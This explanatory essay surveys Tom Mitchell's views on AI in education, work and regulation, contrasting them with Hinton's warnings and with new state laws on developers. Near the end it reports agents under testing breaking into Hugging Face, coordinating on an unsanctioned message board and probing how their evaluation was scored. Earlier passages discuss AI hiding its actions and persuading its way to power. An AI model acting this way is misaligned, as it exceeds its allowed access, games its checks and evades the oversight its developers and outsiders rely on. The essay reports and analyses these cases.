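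The setting may matter as much as the technology. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, contrasts the harm to college students with hints from another study by the same researcher that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle schoolers. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found that students do better while using AI, but that results are mixed when they are tested without it. In an update, Stanford's AI Hub for Education (2026) raised the number of studies with strong causal evidence from 20 to 52 and still warned against generalising across American schools.

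The evidence so far shows that LLM tutors can help, but it does not show a revolution in education. The largest gain in the three trials, in Sierra Leone, was about an eighth of the figure Brynjolfsson quoted for human tutoring, though that trial lasted only eight weeks. None of the trials was designed to test whether a tutor improves by learning from the records of earlier students. The best evidence for that still comes from CK-12, where the gains were real but modest.

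### What the National Academies committee found

Mitchell is less definite about work. He and Brynjolfsson co-chaired the National Academies study *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which is dated 2025 but came out in November 2024. Congress requested the study in the 2021 defence authorisation act, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The two had led a similar study in 2017.

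The committee regarded AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and leads to further inventions, as the steam engine and electricity did. It expected AI to automate routine tasks, such as tracking inventory, and parts of some skilled ones, such as drafting legal documents. With good tools, teachers, health technicians and customer service agents might do their jobs better. The committee also expected productivity to rise, but warned that firms would have to reorganise to get the gains and that workers might not share equally in them.

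In its conclusions, the National Academies committee calls for "wide error bands" and sets out several scenarios, instead of a single forecast, to help governments plan. Mitchell and Brynjolfsson made the same case at a webinar in January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Could Double Productivity Within Decade, Top Researchers Say* (2025), they wanted government to prepare for a wide range of contingencies, including that AI might soon outdo people at producing documents and that robots might take over physical jobs such as delivering packages.

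Most of the recommendations would be useful in any of the scenarios. The committee asked the government to share data on which uses of AI are effective, and to support research on policies that help people move to new jobs, places or industries. It also asked for research on AI that complements workers, and for better ways to measure AI's effects on employment.

Mitchell told Carnegie Mellon University that the changes are "really hard to predict", but said AI was already raising productivity in software development and customer relationship management. He said many of the gains would depend on workers learning to use the new tools, so workers would need retraining and up-to-date information about which skills employers want. He told Smith that government and companies could produce this information by combining their data on job openings, résumés and salaries, while protecting privacy and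 trade secrets.

He also admitted to Smith that he had been wrong before. The 2017 committee thought self-driving cars might be widespread by 2024, and did not foresee that people would hold intelligent conversations with computers. When the new study began in 2022, Mitchell still assumed that robots would affect jobs most. Then ChatGPT appeared, and the committee "had to go back to square one".

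"What Can Machine Learning Do?", which he and Brynjolfsson published in *Science* in 2017, helps explain the surprise. They divided jobs into tasks and asked which suited machine learning. Good candidates had clear inputs and outputs, plenty of digital examples, quick feedback and some tolerance for error. Tasks that required long chains of reasoning, broad background knowledge or physical dexterity were poor candidates. Since most jobs mix the two kinds, they expected machine learning to change many jobs without replacing them entirely. Dividing jobs into tasks is still useful, and the 2024 findings use the same approach. But within a few years LLMs could reason at length and draw on general knowledge, which made the list of unsuitable tasks out of date.

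### What has happened to jobs since

Both the committee and Mitchell mentioned customer service, so it is a good place to check the committee's expectations. An early study by Brynjolfsson found that generative AI made customer service agents at a large software firm more productive. The Special Competitive Studies Project puts the average gain at 14%, and its memo *Generative AI* called the effect on the workforce an "open question." Higher productivity does not necessarily protect jobs, because if each agent handles more calls, a firm needs fewer agents unless the number of calls also grows.

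Brynjolfsson has since found signs that AI has worsened job prospects for some entry-level workers, in a study mentioned in *How AI has transformed the economy*, an interview with him. The study, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (August 2025), which he wrote with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records from the company ADP. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar fall. The comparison accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, but not for every other reason an employer might hire fewer beginners.

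The committee warned that workers might not share equally in the gains from AI. But labour's share of US income has been declining since about 2000, long before ChatGPT, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

Almost any outcome would arguably fit the committee's forecast, which allows for job losses, new jobs, and both at once. *NAS Report Examines Nexus of AI and Workplace* (Social Science Space, 2024) reported that the committee called exact prediction "impossible". Mitchell's mistaken forecast about self-driving cars was more useful in one respect, because he could later see that it was wrong and say so.

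The committee's defence is that it wanted to help people prepare, and a plan can be good or bad even when nobody knows which scenario will come true. Money spent on measuring the labour market, for instance, is useful in every scenario. The study of young workers, for example, used a private company's payroll records, which are close to the kind of data Mitchell wanted government and business to combine. It found a change among 22-to-25-year-olds that a national average could easily have hidden.

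## His view of AI risk and regulation, compared with those who warn of catastrophe

On his Carnegie Mellon University home page, Mitchell writes that he is excited about what the new AI systems could do for healthcare, education and the climate, and that people must think carefully about how to prevent misuse. He opposes "recent suggestions that we simply ban their development". He supports efforts to anticipate AI's effects and help political leaders decide how to react, and he wants governments to prepare for its effects on work without waiting for a firm forecast. He thinks regulation will be useful, "but primarily at the application level", meaning that different uses of AI should have different rules. The alternative is developer-level regulation, which applies to the companies building the most capable models, whatever people use them for.

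The statement has no date but probably comes from 2023, when he was chairing the SCSP task force. The best-known call to stop, an open letter in March 2023, asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That is much less than a ban, and Mitchell doesn't say whose suggestions he had in mind. He left the statement on the page when he added the National Academies report of November 2024, so he presumably still agreed with it then.

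Mitchell has supported at least one ban. In 2015 he signed an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), such weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists him near the top of the signatories, along with Eric Horvitz and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. A ban on these weapons is the strictest form of application-level regulation. It forbids one use but leaves researchers free to develop the same image-recognition methods for other purposes.

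### Diagnosis and driving

Mitchell says, as an example, that governments should regulate AI for medical diagnosis very differently from AI for self-driving cars, but he doesn't list the differences.

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people for a disease that 1% of them have. It catches 90% of the sick people and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones, so it flags 90 sick people and 495 healthy ones. Only about 15% of the people it flags are ill. That may be fine if a doctor orders a second test before treating anyone, but not if a clinic starts treatment based on the program's result alone. A regulator has to know which patients the clinic will screen and what happens after a positive result.

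A self-driving car has no time for a second test, and its mistakes can kill people who never chose to ride in it. Fatal crashes are also rare, which makes safety hard to demonstrate. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the cars cause less than one death per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate on American roads. Valiant's formula, with only one candidate rule, gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death:

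(1/ε) × ln (1/δ) = 100,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles

Here ε is the tolerated chance of a death per mile and δ is the 5% risk of being wrong. A hospital could learn a lot about the screening program from a few thousand patient records, but a regulator could learn almost nothing about fatal crashes from a few thousand miles, so one standard of proof for all AI would suit neither case.

### What he told GiveWell in 2014

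Long before ChatGPT, Mitchell discussed the dangers of AI with GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities. GiveWell published *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), a set of notes written by its staff that gives his main points but not his exact words.

Much of the conversation was about privacy. Mitchell complained that society shared too little data and protected it clumsily. For example, if a doctor diagnosed a dangerous infection, smartphone location records could identify everyone who had spent much time near the patient in the past few days. He thought most people saw privacy as all or nothing and didn't know about techniques that let researchers learn from data while revealing less about each person.

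A simple technique of this kind, though not one from the notes, is randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin and answers a sensitive question truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. If a share p of the group has the disease, the expected share of "yes" answers is

y = p/2 + 1/4

so a researcher can estimate p as 2y − 1/2, although no single "yes" proves that the person is ill. Mitchell's interest in such methods seems to have lasted. The episode description in Metacast's *Tom Mitchell on AI's Past, Present, and Future* (2025) includes mathematical ways of preserving privacy among the subjects of his May 2025 interview.

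Mitchell's second concern in 2014 was computer viruses. A virus on a phone could impersonate the phone's owner by email and then block the calls that would expose the fraud. Machine learning might make viruses cleverer, and criminals had an obvious incentive to build them.

GiveWell also asked about extremely intelligent AI, a concern that Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig raise in their textbook. Mitchell thought this less serious than viruses or privacy, and probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years. One reason was that researchers, unlike virus writers, had little incentive to create something that threatened society. But he thought a threat might arise by accident in the very long run. Programs such as his own Never-Ending Language Learner read the web passively, but researchers were interested in letting them host web pages or send emails. A more sophisticated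 program might become hard to understand, and if it had some motive to hide what it was doing, it might cause unexpected harm. He thought the question deserved at least a little attention.

The argument about incentives works only if useful AI and dangerous AI are different products. Companies have strong reasons to build very capable systems, and if the danger comes with the capability, they can create the danger without wanting to. Mitchell also said in 2014 that people could mostly understand what such programs learned and why they made their decisions. That is not true of LLMs, which Russell (2023) called opaque in testimony to the US Senate, saying that this leads to severe problems for safety and regulation. Mitchell is not known to have repeated or withdrawn his 2014 ranking since.

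About a year after the conversation, he signed the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. Hinton, LeCun and fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio also signed. Hinton and LeCun now disagree about whether AI threatens humanity, so Mitchell's signature shows that he supported the research but not which of them he agrees with.

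### The 2023 task force

In 2023 Mitchell and Andrew Moore, a former dean of computer science at CMU, co-chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project's task force on generative AI. The organization thanked them for bringing together companies and researchers who build the most advanced models. Its staff wrote the report but incorporated the task force's recommendations, so Mitchell had some influence on the text.

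The SCSP staff memo on regulation, *Governance of Generative AI*, advised the United States to govern AI by sector and to rely first on existing regulators. Because regulators could not examine every model, the memo recommended that they concentrate on uses with very large benefits or harms, judged by how likely the effects were and how many people they would reach. Regulators were to make this assessment when they foresaw a new use, when somebody was developing or proposing one, and after an existing system had had a large effect. The memo treated fake images and audio as the most urgent problem because the 2024 elections were approaching.

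This is close to Mitchell's view, but it isn't evidence of his influence, because SCSP had published the same principles in 2022, before the task force existed. The staff also went further than he does on his home page. They suggested that Congress consider a central AI authority for problems that cut across sectors, and that the law require companies to disclose information about their commercial models and training data. They also proposed an international forum that would include China. Any country hosting a developer whose model had used more than a set amount of computing power in training would be a full member, regardless of how the model was used, and the developers themselves would have a vote.

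Mitchell and Reid Hoffman discussed the future of generative AI at SCSP's summit. Eight days earlier, Prakash (2023) reported in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’* that Hoffman opposed a halt. Mitchell also opposed a ban, but without a transcript of their discussion, nobody can tell whether they agreed on anything more specific.

### Hinton's answer to Mitchell

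The most direct comparison between Mitchell and someone who warns of catastrophe comes from the February 2026 episode of Mitchell's podcast. Mitchell noted that Hinton was famous for warning about some of AI's risks, and asked him what people working in the field should do in response.

Hinton answered that in early 2023 he had come to see AI as a better form of intelligence than ours, because copies of a network can share what they learn. Each copy processes different data and calculates how its connections should change. The copies then combine these changes and all make the same update, so each benefits from the others' data. Hinton estimates that one exchange in a network with a trillion connections carries around a trillion bits, while a person conveys perhaps a hundred bits in a sentence.

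Those figures probably exaggerate the advantage. A trillion bits is the size of the message, much of which may be noise or repetition, whereas a single good sentence can save a listener months of work. But even a much smaller advantage could matter a great deal. Hinton expects the advantage to grow once AI agents act in the real world. A single program can't speed up its experience there because it has to wait for people to reply, but a thousand copies could collect nearly three years of experience in a day.

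Faster learning alone does not give a machine a reason to take power. Hinton also claims that agents much smarter than people could become more powerful than people, and that they would need only to talk to do so because they would be so persuasive. He thinks technology executives imagine AI as a brilliant secretary they can always fire, and he doesn't expect that arrangement to last. He sees the main problem as how to stop such systems from ever wanting to take over.

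Hinton says most experts on neural networks expect superintelligence, AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, within twenty years. He was giving his impression, not citing a survey, and he noted that Dario Amodei, who expects it in three years, runs an AI company. Hinton's own estimate is very likely more than five years and perhaps as many as twenty, or 2031 to 2046 if counted from 2026. In 2014, Mitchell saw no significant concern for a period ending somewhere between 2034 and 2054. Both forecasts could be right, but if superintelligence arrives in ten years and is as dangerous as Hinton fears, Mitchell's later date was badly wrong.

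The only example Hinton knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. Evolution made the baby's crying unbearable to her and made caring for it rewarding. He wants researchers to build AI that cares more about people than about itself, and he says people would have to accept being the babies. Russell, by contrast, told the Senate he was working on how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". Hinton can accept that AI may end up in control, provided it does not want to replace us.

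Hinton proposes that institutes in different countries do this research. Each would experiment on its own country's most advanced AI and share methods for making AI care about people, but not methods for making it smarter. He thinks the two kinds of method are largely separate, so rival governments could cooperate as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. He and Eric Schmidt, who chairs SCSP, had discussed the danger with a member of China's Politburo in Shanghai.

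The history of ChatGPT is a reason to doubt that the methods are so separate, because the human feedback that made OpenAI's model behave better also made it much more useful. A government might hesitate to give a rival a technique that would make the rival's AI more dependable in a cyberattack, even if the AI became no smarter. The research on lie detectors for LLMs also suggests that an institute would have trouble checking whether a system really cared about people or only acted as if it did.

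Mitchell neither endorsed nor disputed any of this on air. Hinton himself changed the subject to one of his former students. Mitchell then remarked on how many of those students now lead the field, and asked for Hinton's advice to new PhD students. The series is about the people behind machine learning, so Mitchell had little reason to start a debate. His question assumes that AI carries some risk, but he already says so on his home page.

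On his home page, Mitchell writes about people misusing AI, whereas Hinton mainly fears systems that act against people without being told to. Trotter and colleagues quoted both men in a 2024 story. Mitchell talked about which jobs would appear and disappear, and Hinton said that a takeover by AI "would mean the end of people", but the reporters chose those quotations.

### Regulating uses or developers

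Mitchell's only argument for application-level regulation is his example, so the following assessment is not his. The case for such regulation is that harm usually depends on the setting. Medical and transport regulators already know their fields and can demand proof where a mistake would be serious, without burdening someone who uses the same model to plan a holiday.

One objection is that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. In testimony on openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a model might be used in healthcare today and in space exploration tomorrow, and that regulating it one use at a time was "whac-a-mole". He applied this only to the more extreme risks, which he thought came from the model itself, and accepted application-level rules for other risks. The objection has little force for those other risks, because a medical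 regulator, for example, can insist on approving every diagnostic program without knowing what else people do with the model inside it.

Ordinary products often need rules for the product itself and rules for how it is used. *From emotional bonds with chatbots to the impact of AI* (Robinsonjohnson, 2025) reported a clash at a CMU summit between two of Mitchell's colleagues, Carol Smith and Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member. Smith compared releasing AI to letting unregulated microwaves into our kitchens. Governments limit how much radiation a microwave oven may leak, and the manufacturer must meet that limit whatever the owner cooks. A restaurant that uses the oven must still follow food safety rules.

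Application-level regulation is harder to apply to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

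No hospital, car maker or other customer was using these agents, so a regulator who waited for an application would have acted too late. A government could classify the testing of dangerous skills as an application, but that rule would bind developers before they released anything, so it would in effect regulate developers rather than applications. The incident also combined two dangers that Mitchell ranked separately in 2014. He worried about malicious software because criminals wanted it, and worried less about advanced AI because researchers had no reason to build a threatening system. In this case, AI agents carried out a break-in that their developer had not asked for. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it showed that a model can harm outsiders before anyone has put it to use.

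Three American states have passed laws that apply to AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describe the laws' main requirements.

| State law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
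| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | For developers with annual revenue above $500 million: published safety frameworks and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

These requirements apply whether the model is used in a clinic or a car. But they mostly concern disclosure, so a company could publish a framework, report on time and still run a badly contained test. Revenue is also a crude measure of danger, since a small company might train a risky model.

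Amodei, who heads Anthropic, would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. Anthropic would have to obey such rules, but it might also gain from them if smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

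Amodei and Mitchell both oppose a general pause on AI, but they differ on where regulation should focus. Their positions are compatible up to a point. Mitchell wrote "primarily", which leaves room for some rules on developers, and those rules would not be enough on their own, because no audit of a developer can show that a hospital is using a model safely on its patients. How strongly developers need to be regulated depends on where the worst harms are likely to begin. Regulators of particular uses can address most of these harms if they come mainly from careless or malicious use, but only rules on developers will apply in time if a model can do serious damage during training or testing.
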